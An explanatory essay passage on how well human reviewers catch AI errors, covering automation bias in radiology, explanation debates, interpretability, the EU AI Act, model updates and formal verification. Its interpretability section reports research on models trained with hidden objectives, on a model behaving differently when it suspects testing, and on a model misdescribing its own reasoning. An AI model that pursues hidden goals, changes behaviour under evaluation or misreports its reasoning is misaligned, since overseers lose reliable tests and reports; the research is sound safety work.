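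### Accepting wrong advice

People tend to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence points against it, which psychologists call automation bias. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the researchers told them was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

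| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high, which would lead to false alarms. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, warns against applying these figures to clinics. Thirty per cent of the suggestions were wrong, far more than in systems hospitals use, and no patient depended on the answer. The experiment also compared good advice with bad advice rather than with no advice, so some of the gap may have arisen because the 12 mammograms with bad advice were harder.

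In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, with and without AI. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 23% of scans unremarkable, down from 63% without AI, while very experienced readers stayed at 63%. There were only 30 readings per group, but the results suggest that experts can resist a false alarm when they can judge the marked spot for themselves.

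When an AI raises no alarm, human reviewers have no flagged finding to check. In *Automation bias in action* (2026), ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read the same 60 cases first without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The readers handled the AI's false alarms well, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

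This undermines the idea that a person provides an independent second check. Suppose an AI misses 10 cancers in 100. If readers who haven't seen its output find 71% of those 10, both miss about 3. If readers who have seen it find 39%, both miss about 6. The study shows that a hospital can't estimate the joint miss rate from how well its readers perform without AI. It doesn't show that readers miss more cancers overall when they use AI, because the researchers had filled the test with AI errors.

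AI advice can also reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had radiologists read a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer. With AI, their sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and their specificity rose from 67% to 86%. For 100 women with cancer and 100 without, that means 6 more missed cancers and 19 fewer false alarms. AI therefore improved the results on that set only if a missed cancer is less than about three times as harmful as a false alarm.

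### Overriding right advice

Reviewers can do as much damage by trusting a machine too little as by trusting it too much, the danger highlighted by research on automation bias. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage from too little trust using mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres, where two people normally read each mammogram. In the study, Google's AI replaced the second reader. Pairs of human readers then settled disagreements, and at one centre they also reviewed cases that both the first reader and the AI wanted to recall. The records covered more than three years of follow-up, so the researchers knew about cancers that appeared later.

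| | Before the pairs' review | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer recalled, of 723 | 473 | 356 |
| Women without cancer recalled, of 44,879 | about 5,300 | about 1,440 |

The review spared about 3,860 healthy women a recall but also ruled out recall for about 117 women with cancer, so it avoided roughly 33 false alarms for each cancer it missed. The AI had correctly flagged 93 of the women whom the pairs of readers decided not to recall. In 80 of these cases, the cancer was found only after the original screening, through symptoms or at the next screening three years later. The AI might have allowed doctors to find those cancers earlier, but the readers' decisions removed most of that advantage.

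Some of these decisions were reasonable. Among the 84 cases in which experts had recorded the cancer's position, the AI had marked the wrong place in 36. The readers looked there and found nothing suspicious, and a recall might not have found the cancer either. But in 24 cases the AI marked only the cancer, and the readers still overruled it. Warren and colleagues think better explanations could help here. That seems plausible, since a reader who doubts a correct alarm has already been alerted and needs a reason to look again. When the AI misses a cancer and the reader trusts it, the reader still needs a reason to start looking.

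People can also fail to benefit from a language model's good advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Those who could use GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial didn't measure which. Newer models are much stronger, and if their users respond in the same way, more of the users' mistakes will come from overriding the model.

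### Training and warnings

Telling people about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors did no harm in the other three cases, the loss in the affected cases was about 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

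A trial published in 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, had a more hopeful result. It gave 72 trained doctors six cases, again with errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

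The traffic light shows the doctor which cases to check, as the note about unusual apartments did, but not how the model reached its answer, so it works more like a warning than an explanation. Its success may also be hard to repeat in practice. The researchers had inserted the errors on purpose, and there was no particular reason to expect the other models to make the same ones. Models from different companies often make the same natural mistakes, and the light would then be green despite the error.

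### The dispute over post-hoc explanations

These experiments bear on a dispute about whether doctors should want explanations of opaque models at all. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, argue that regulators shouldn't require them. They accept Rudin's point that an explanation can only approximate the model, and say such explanations give doctors "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how the model works. After an accident, an explanation that doesn't match the model's actual calculation may mislead investigators.

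They also think that requiring explanations would restrict which models companies could sell, since the most complex ones are the hardest to approximate. They say regulators should instead ask for clinical trials that show how a device performs when its intended users operate it. They make an exception for decisions such as who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines. For those, they would use an interpretable model even if it were less accurate, because patients are owed a fair procedure.

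In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) also recommend thorough validation instead of explanations of individual decisions. A heatmap may show that a model relied on part of a lung, but not whether it responded to a sign of pneumonia there or to something irrelevant. The doctor has to supply the reason, and may well assume that the model used the same evidence a doctor would have used.

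In the main reply, *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, Hatherley and two colleagues argue that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's calculation. Scientists, for example, learn from simplified models that are literally false. In one experiment they cite, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when the input changed. A doctor who can make such predictions knows something about when to trust the model, even without knowing how it works.

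They also cite the 2024 experiment with radiologists, in which heatmaps raised accuracy by 4.7 percentage points. This is good evidence that explanations can help a team. But they quote its general conclusion that experts with explanations were more likely to overrule wrong predictions. That didn't hold for the radiologists, who improved by accepting more of the correct advice.

That result helps reconcile the two sides. If explanations mainly make people more willing to agree with a model, people will make fewer errors by overriding a good model and more by accepting a bad one. Such explanations help while the model is nearly always right, but they are a poor safeguard against the hidden faults that worry the critics.

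Hatherley and his colleagues accept that explanations can encourage over-reliance. They suggest making doctors record their own judgement before they see the AI's, or making them wait 30 seconds to see it. The apartment experiments give some support to the first suggestion. But recording a judgement first takes time, and a hospital that bought the system to save its radiologists' time may stop requiring it.

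### Looking inside neural networks

Heatmaps are a crude way to study a network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how the network calculates its output. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers commonly train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the activity into a larger number of features, few of which are active at once. They label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. Then they suppress or strengthen it and see whether the output changes as the label would predict. This last step gives better evidence than a heatmap because it tests what the feature does.

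Tracing a model's internal computation can show that its own account of its reasoning is wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it produced an explanation of the standard school method of carrying the one. A reviewer who checked that explanation would have found the arithmetic correct but would not have learned how the model got the sum.

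Researchers can also find faults by inspecting a model's internals and training data. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and questions to the model. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Also in 2025, Anthropic found internal features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to suspecting that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed these features, the model misbehaved more in some tests, an effect that ordinary testing would have had difficulty showing.

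Researchers can find a dangerous fault in a network by understanding only the part that causes it. Showing that the network has no such fault is much harder, because they would have to account for everything it might do. Lindsey and colleagues said that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those it captured only part of the calculation.

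Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a fault, and an audit would find it three times out of four. A clean audit cuts the chance to about 2.7%. If the audit would find the fault only one time in four, the chance falls only to 7.7%. Nobody knows how often an audit would find a fault that no one has thought of. The three teams' success is a weak guide, because they knew that something was wrong and were looking for a fault that other researchers had planted.

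In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expressed hope that interpretability could work like an MRI scan for AI and said the company aimed to use it to detect most problems reliably by 2027. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that these methods are unlikely to give high confidence that a model is safe, though they are worth having as one protection among several. Earlier that year, his team reported that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than a linear classifier trained on the network's activity, which is a much simpler method.

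A network has far too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers use language models to write the labels and score how well they fit. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that these scores vary mainly because of how researchers set up the process. A high score may therefore reflect the set-up more than any understanding of the network.

Oh and Jin (2026) point out in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even an accurate model and a faithful account of it don't together show that the world works as the model does. A perfect account of the pneumonia network would probably have included the asthma pattern, but doctors would still have needed outside knowledge to see the danger. At best, research into network internals would make an opaque model as easy to inspect as a readable one.

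### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies on both transparency and human review. Providers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also include instructions that state the system's accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may be dangerous. They could meet much of this requirement with good test results, and it is not the general demand for post-hoc explanations that Babic and colleagues feared. People affected by certain high-risk decisions also have a right to an explanation of the system's role.

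The Act also requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

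These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside safety approval. Under the Act as adopted, the second group included many medical devices.

The delay gives companies time to find out whether their reviewers catch errors. The doctors in Pakistan had training, knew about the problem and were free to ignore the AI, but its wrong advice still misled them. A company could satisfy the wording of the Act with reviewers who do no better than those doctors. Companies would get better evidence by mixing cases with known answers into the reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many wrong outputs the reviewers accept and how many right ones they override.

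The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring an independent check for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. This protects people against false matches, but nobody has to review cases where the system finds no match.

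## Whether learned systems can be maintained like other software

When a reviewer catches an error, somebody still has to correct the system to prevent the error from recurring. A program is maintainable if engineers can find the cause of a fault, change the faulty part, test it separately and work out what else the change affects. Critics of opaque models argue that none of these steps works properly on a system trained from data.

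### Repairing a program and repairing a model

Suppose a car's emergency brake acts too late on wet roads. The program calculates the stopping distance as v²/2a, where v is the speed in metres per second and a is the deceleration the tyres allow. An engineer finds that a is always set to 7, which is reasonable for dry tarmac but too high for wet. At 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h, the program calculates a stopping distance of about 29 metres, but with a wet-road value of 4, the car needs 50. The engineer adds the wet-road value, tests the calculation at a range of speeds, and uses a tool to list every other part of the program that relies on it. If only the cruise control does, the engineer tests that too and leaves the rest alone.

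Suppose a car's learned detector misses pedestrians who carry umbrellas. Its answers depend on millions of numbers, most of which also help it recognise other things, so an engineer has no line of code defining a pedestrian to correct. The engineer can add pictures of people with umbrellas and retrain the detector, but training adjusts all the numbers together, so the new version may also treat cyclists and road signs differently. The detector has no separate umbrella part to test, and no tool can list the other cases that have changed.

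This argument goes back to *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), in which Sculley, Holt and other Google engineers warned that learned systems are quick to build but can be very expensive to maintain. "Technical debt" is a programmers' metaphor for the later cost of moving fast now. They summed up the main difficulty as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and applied it to inputs, training settings and the choice of data.

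When one input to a model changes, retraining can also change the weights on its other inputs, even in a model with only two weights. Suppose a model estimates the depth of a crack in a blade from two sensors with equally large random errors. The best estimate gives each sensor a weight of 0.5. If the first sensor wears out and its typical error doubles, the best weights become 0.2 and 0.8. The second sensor hasn't changed, but retraining changes its weight too, and the estimate changes for every blade on which the sensors disagree.

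Anyone can read this model, so opacity doesn't cause entanglement, and requiring interpretable models wouldn't remove it. Readability does make manual repair possible. When a doctor redraws the asthma chart in the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, only the scores of patients with asthma change, and the doctor knows by how much. Retraining the model would lose that advantage, because all 56 charts could change.

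### Hidden dependencies and feedback loops

Compilers can trace which pieces of code depend on one another, but Sculley and colleagues found that similar tools for data were far less common. As a result, even improving one system can harm a model that relies on its data. Suppose a hospital's blood analyser has always read slightly high, and the hospital's sepsis model has learned to allow for this. If a technician corrects the analyser, the model will underestimate the risk of sepsis until somebody retrains it. The hospital could keep giving the model uncorrected values, but maintaining a separate version of the data costs money, and that version becomes outdated.

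Other decisions can also come to depend on a model's output. A manager might use the sepsis scores to decide how many nurses each ward needs, without telling the team that maintains the model. A retrained version that predicts sepsis better but gives lower scores overall would then leave wards short of staff.

*Declarative Machine Learning Systems* (Molino and Ré, 2021) compares learned systems with databases. A company can change how a database stores its records without rewriting the programs that use them, but a change in the size or distribution of the data often forces developers to change a learned system's code. A bug in a new version of the component that splits text into pieces can also make every later component give wrong results.

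Feedback loops are harder to handle, because the model changes the data used to train its successor. Suppose 1,000 patients share a warning sign and 300 of them would develop sepsis without early treatment. The model raises an alarm for all 1,000, and treatment reduces the number of cases to 100. In the new records, the sign carries a 10% risk instead of 30%. Treatment has hidden the risk, as it did in the pneumonia data, but here the model's alarms prompted the treatment. If the hospital retrains the model on these records and sets the alarm threshold at 15%, the alarms for this sign stop, and 300 of the next 1,000 patients who have it develop sepsis.

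Sculley and colleagues suggest adding some randomness to a system's decisions, or keeping part of the data free from the system's influence. An advertiser can do this easily, but a hospital would have to withhold useful alarms from some patients. In *Tutorial: Safe and Reliable Machine Learning*, Saria and Subbaswamy (2019) called maintenance "a largely open area". The unsolved problems they listed include how to tell when a model needs an update and how to update it safely.

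### Updates that break correct answers

An update can reduce the number of errors and still introduce new ones. For example, a model might make 50 errors in 1,000 cases and its replacement 40, of which 25 are new.

| | Old version right | Old version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version right | 925 | 35 | 960 |
| New version wrong | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The update corrected 35 errors but broke 25 cases that used to be right. Programmers call this kind of loss a regression, and machine learning researchers call each broken case a negative flip.

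Whether this update is an improvement depends on the kinds of errors it corrected and introduced. If the 35 corrected errors were false alarms at £10,000 each and the 25 new ones are misses at £100,000 each, the update saves £350,000 and costs £2.5 million. The gain in accuracy may also be due to chance. If the two versions were equally accurate, a split of 60 changed cases at least as uneven as 35 to 25 would happen about a quarter of the time.

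Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, showed that negative flips can occur even when the design and data stay the same. They compared two copies of an image network trained from different random starting points. Both classified 78.3% of the test photographs correctly, but they gave different answers on 10.4% of them. If half of these differences were new errors, replacing one copy with the other would cause new errors on about 5% of the photographs without changing the overall accuracy.

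The problem persists in language models. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examines updates to several small models whose weights anyone can download. On 3,000 multiple-choice questions, Qwen3 scored 2.1 percentage points higher than Qwen2.5. Yet it missed 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly, so it must have corrected about 430 of Qwen2.5's errors. Qwen2.5 was right on only 41.5% of the questions, and neither model could reason before answering, so some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. On school mathematics problems, where both models worked through the steps, the update broke only 31 of 1,196 correct answers, or about one in 39. Regressions are therefore a smaller problem on tasks the old version had nearly mastered, but they still occur.

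### Limiting regressions

A copy of the old model would have no negative flips, but no improvements either. Yan and colleagues tried to get most of both by adding a penalty during training:

total loss = ordinary error + λ × Σ (α + β × c) × D

D measures how far the new model's output for a training case is from the old model's, and c is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong. Training therefore penalizes the new model more for departing from a correct answer than from a mistake. In one test, this reduced negative flips from 6.44% of all cases to 2.35%, while the overall error rate rose slightly, from 30.3% to 30.5%. Simply giving extra weight to the cases the old model got right hardly helped. Averaging the outputs of many networks reduced negative flips to 1.70% and also improved accuracy, but the combined model was about 16 times as large.

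*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) considers updates that add new categories to a classifier, as would happen if the weld network's owners added a fifth type of flaw. New categories reduce the margin by which the correct category outscores the others, so a small shift can then turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The proposed training method protects the margins of the old categories, but may leave the model worse at the new ones.

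Teaching a model to abstain is also an update, and it can make the model decline questions it used to answer correctly. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) leaves the answering model unchanged and adds a separate veto, with a threshold that limits how many correct answers the veto blocks. This is close to ordinary modular engineering, because the veto can withhold an answer but can't replace it.

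Replacing a whole component is less predictable. Many language models rely on a retriever, a separate program that finds relevant documents. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures which individual queries get worse results when an independently trained retriever replaces the old one, since a better average can hide those losses.

An operator can also keep both versions and send risky cases to the old one, but those cases are hard to recognise. Among questions the old model had answered correctly, Sheng and Lu could use the new model's confidence to predict fairly well which ones it would get wrong, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85 on the main multiple-choice test. But in real use nobody knows which questions the old model would have got right, and on the full set of questions the AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. When they sent the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model, only one of three trials gave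 a clear net gain, equal to about three programming problems out of 164. They had also picked the warning signal after seeing the results, so an operator would probably do worse.

### Editing a single behaviour

Model editing tries to change one behaviour without retraining. The best-known method comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which treats a layer of a language model as a store that turns one pattern of activity into another. Suppose an editor wants the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Let W be the layer's weights, k* the pattern for the Eiffel Tower and v* the output that would lead the model to answer "Rome". In simplified form, the edited weights are

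W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) k*ᵀ / (k*ᵀk*).

Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*, so the edit works for the Eiffel Tower. The edit also changes the output for any other pattern k that overlaps with k*, by k*ᵀk / k*ᵀk* times the full change. A pattern with a 30% overlap therefore gets 30% of the edit, while one with no overlap is unaffected. The full method reduces this spillover by accounting for which patterns are common.

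*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) goes further and restricts the change to directions that a large sample of other facts doesn't use. This protects the sampled facts, but a network may contain much that isn't in the sample.

Methods for editing models perform poorly in realistic conditions. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang, Sun and colleagues report that they succeeded in 38.5% of cases, compared with the 96.8% earlier tests suggested. Those tests gave the model parts of the correct answer as it responded. When the team applied edits one after another, as a maintainer would, the methods failed badly by the 1,000th edit.

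Finding the place to edit is also difficult. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the layer where a fact appeared to be stored was a poor guide to the best layer to edit. Someone who locates a fact in a network may still not know where to change it, whereas a programmer who finds a faulty line normally knows where the repair belongs. These methods also need a definite target, such as a city. To stop a network from mistaking certain shadows for tumours, someone would first have to specify which shadows.

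### What happens to the old evidence

After an update, the old version's test results apply to the new one only as far as the two behave alike. If the old version's error rate is e and the two versions disagree on a share d of cases, the new version's error rate is at most e + d.

Suppose the old version made no errors in 3,000 cases, so its error rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. If an update changed 10.4% of answers, the difference Yan and colleagues found between their two networks, the old test would show only that the new version errs on less than 10.5% of cases. But if the two versions gave the same answers on 30,000 new cases, the disagreement rate would be below 0.01% and the new error rate below 0.11%, with at least 90% confidence overall. Nobody has to label those 30,000 cases, so this is an easy way to keep using old evidence after very small updates.

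Developers can also run the new version on the original 3,000 cases. The test is valid if they haven't used those cases for training, but it becomes less reliable if they keep using it to choose between versions. A version that errs once in 1,000 cases has about a 5% chance of making no errors on all 3,000. If developers try 20 such versions whose errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one makes no errors, and they may release it believing it is better than the others.

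Developers can't rerun evidence from the real world on a new version of a learned system. A driverless car's clean record depends on how other drivers responded to it, and a recording doesn't show how they would have responded to a different version. An assessor must also decide again how much prior confidence the new version deserves, and an opaque update provides little basis for that decision.

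### Regression tests, staged release and rollback

Defenders of learned systems reply that software companies already have ways to update things they don't fully understand. One is a regression suite, a fixed set of cases that every new version must pass. For a learned model, this can be too strict. In the example of 1,000 cases, the update broke 25 of the 950 cases the model used to get right, or 2.6%. About 93% of updates like this one would fail a suite of 100 cases drawn at random from those 950, even though they reduce errors overall. In an ordinary program, an engineer could repair the failed cases and keep the rest of the update. But retraining a model to fix them may break others, so developers have to reserve the strict rule for a short list of cases that must never fail, such as a child crossing in front of the car.

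A better general check is to run both versions on the same new cases while only the old one acts. If the decision is yes or no, exactly one version is right whenever they disagree. In the example, experts would need to judge only the 60 disagreements to learn that the update corrected 35 errors and introduced 25 new ones, and they could count misses and false alarms separately. They would not find the 15 errors that both versions made, but those errors don't affect the comparison.

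The company can then release the update to a few sites and monitor it. Sculley and colleagues recommend checking that the share of positive predictions matches the share of positive outcomes, and limiting how many actions a system can take before someone investigates. These measures help catch a sudden failure but are weak at detecting a few extra misses, for the same reason that counting alarms was weak in the scanner example.

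If something goes wrong, the company can restore the old version, provided it also kept the old inputs. This works best when the company finds errors quickly. If a hospital updates its tumour detector every month and discovers a missed tumour two years later, it has updated the detector about 24 times since the error. Updating less often would give the hospital more time to learn about each version, but would leave known errors in place for longer.

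### Pre-agreed change plans

A company normally needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change to a medical device. Under a law passed in December 2022, the company can instead submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the changes it covers without applying each time.

The agency's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2024), recommends that a plan include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A company might plan to retrain a tumour detector on images from new scanners and state in advance the sensitivity and specificity each new version must reach. If a version fails,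 the company can't release it under the plan.

Setting the criteria beforehand is sensible because it stops a company from choosing whichever test makes the new version look best, and it gets improvements to patients sooner than a full application would. But criteria based on averages won't reveal regressions. The update that corrected 35 errors and introduced 25 would pass a requirement that accuracy must not fall. If false positives and false negatives are both costly, the plan should therefore also set separate limits on newly missed cases and new false alarms. It should require fresh test cases periodically, since a long series of updates could otherwise become tuned to the original set.

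### Faults in ordinary software

Conventional programs can hide serious faults for years, so comparing learned models with an ideal program would be unfair. Sculley and colleagues mention the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete code behaved unexpectedly.

Horizon, the flawed accounting software behind the postmasters' convictions, did far more harm. Fujitsu supplied it to the British Post Office, and from 1999 it recorded the takings of post office branches. It sometimes showed shortfalls that didn't exist, which the Post Office treated as evidence of theft or false accounting. English law presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary, so the accused had to find faults in a system they couldn't inspect. In 2019 the High Court ruled in *Bates v Post Office* that bugs in Horizon had caused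 such shortfalls. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

Horizon produced false positives against postmasters, and nobody would let them check the system. People had written its rules by hand, but that didn't help while the Post Office insisted that the system was sound. So we can't assume that readable software will be corrected, or that its owner will admit its faults.

Horizon also shows that investigators can trace individual faults in readable software when they look. The court could examine specific bugs. One, named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, dated back to 2000, and Fujitsu fixed it in 2006. Investigators could explain how that bug produced a false shortfall and search for other branches with the same symptoms. If a retrained network had produced the shortfalls, they might have shown that it was unreliable, but they would have struggled to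 tell one postmaster what had gone wrong in her accounts. Courts and regulators should demand error records from both kinds of system, but they have fewer other ways to establish the truth about a learned one.

### Checked programs written by AI

Engineers can use an opaque model without having to maintain its decisions if they ask it to write a program, which they then check, instead of asking it to decide each case. Once the program passes, it doesn't matter how the model came up with it or whether the next version of the model would have written something different.

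The strongest check is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a precise specification for every permitted input. Experts used to need years to produce such proofs for large programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. These libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The team turned each test into a statement about all inputs, Claude wrote a proof, and the proof checker Rocq verified every step. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

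Nobody has to read the 180 million lines of proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026), because the checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. A mistake by Claude makes the proof fail instead of letting a fault through. The work took a few weeks and covered 239 test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). On a simplified model of the computer, each program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check for any input under 64 MB.

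Formal verification solves most of the maintenance problem because its evidence doesn't weaken over time as a set of test cases does. When engineers change a verified program, they can run the checker again. If the proof still holds, the property is true of every permitted input, including untested ones. If it doesn't, they find out before release and can ask the AI for a repair or a new proof.

A proof guarantees only what its specification states, so a library proved never to crash may still return wrong answers. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written for a company that sells verification, makes this point and argues that, because proofs have become easier to produce, the hard work is now choosing the specification and the assumptions. The part that people must trust can also be large. Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind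 the messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. Checking those 26,000 lines at 100 an hour would take one person more than six working weeks, which is feasible for software that protects many people's messages and far easier than reading the proofs.

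A program's judgement of a tumour scan can't be proved correct in the way that "the program never crashes" can, because that statement has an exact meaning and a tumour has no complete specification. Such a specification would itself be a tumour detector. An AI could write a program with rules about the size, edges and brightness of a shadow, but a proof about it would be as limited as one about the three-rule list on rearrest, and the program would probably make more errors than a neural network.

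Many of the parts around the network have exact specifications. Engineers could prove that the software never attaches a scan to the wrong patient's record, that it applies the agreed threshold, and that it refers every case in the doubtful band. They could also prove that a drone's guard keeps it inside set coordinates, since that rule is easy to define. Easier proofs make a protective design more practical, but the hospital must still count the network's misses and false alarms, and repeat the count after each update.

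## What deployed systems show about both kinds of error

Operators can count a system's misses and false alarms only if they eventually find out the truth about each case. How soon they find out, if at all, varies greatly between breast-cancer screening, driverless taxis, hurricane forecasting and welfare-fraud checks. In all four, both kinds of error are harmful, and people did the work before machines did, so the systems can be compared with people.

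### Breast-cancer screening

In many screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and the clinic recalls a woman for more tests if they find something suspicious. A false positive is a recall of a woman without cancer. A false negative usually appears later as an interval cancer, which is a cancer diagnosed between a clear screening and the next scheduled one.

The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups in 2021 and 2022. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual. In the other, an AI system called Transpara marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. A radiologist still read every mammogram.

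*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the recalls. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) added the interval cancers after two years of follow-up, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers.

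| | With AI (53,043 women) | Two radiologists (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

This result is unusually easy to evaluate because neither error rate rose noticeably. A health service can call the change an improvement without first agreeing on how many false recalls are as bad as one missed cancer. The change also reduces the number of readings by 44%.

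The claim that AI reduces missed cancers is less certain. Lund University reports 12% fewer interval cancers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out a 20% increase, and it narrowly did.

The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, yet doctors found 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other, counting interval cancers. Chance may account for some of the difference. Some of the 65 extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening without AI, so finding them early may have helped. Others might never have caused harm. If the AI group had also contained 355 cancers and missed 82, its sensitivity would have been 76.9%, and the gain would have been less than half the one reported.

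Overdiagnosis is the detection of a cancer that would never have caused harm. It has the same consequences as a serious false positive, since the woman may have unnecessary surgery, but it appears as a success in every table. The main candidates are in situ cancers, which have not spread beyond the duct or lobule where they began. The AI group had 68 of these and the other group had 45, though about half of the increase was in high-grade cancers, which are more likely to become dangerous. Sánchez points out that the trial was not designed to measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so its effect on both is unknown.

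Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, lists other limits of the trial in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). It tested one AI system with one type of mammography machine in one country, and its radiologists had moderate to high experience. The experiments on automation bias suggest that less experienced radiologists might do worse when they are the only person reading a mammogram.

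A larger German study, PRAIM, covers more machines and clinics but was not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Radiologists could use a viewer made by Vara, a company whose staff helped write the study. The viewer's AI tags the least suspicious images as normal. If a radiologist clears an image that the AI rates as highly suspicious, the viewer shows an alert and marks the suspicious area. The AI gives no assessment of the images in between.

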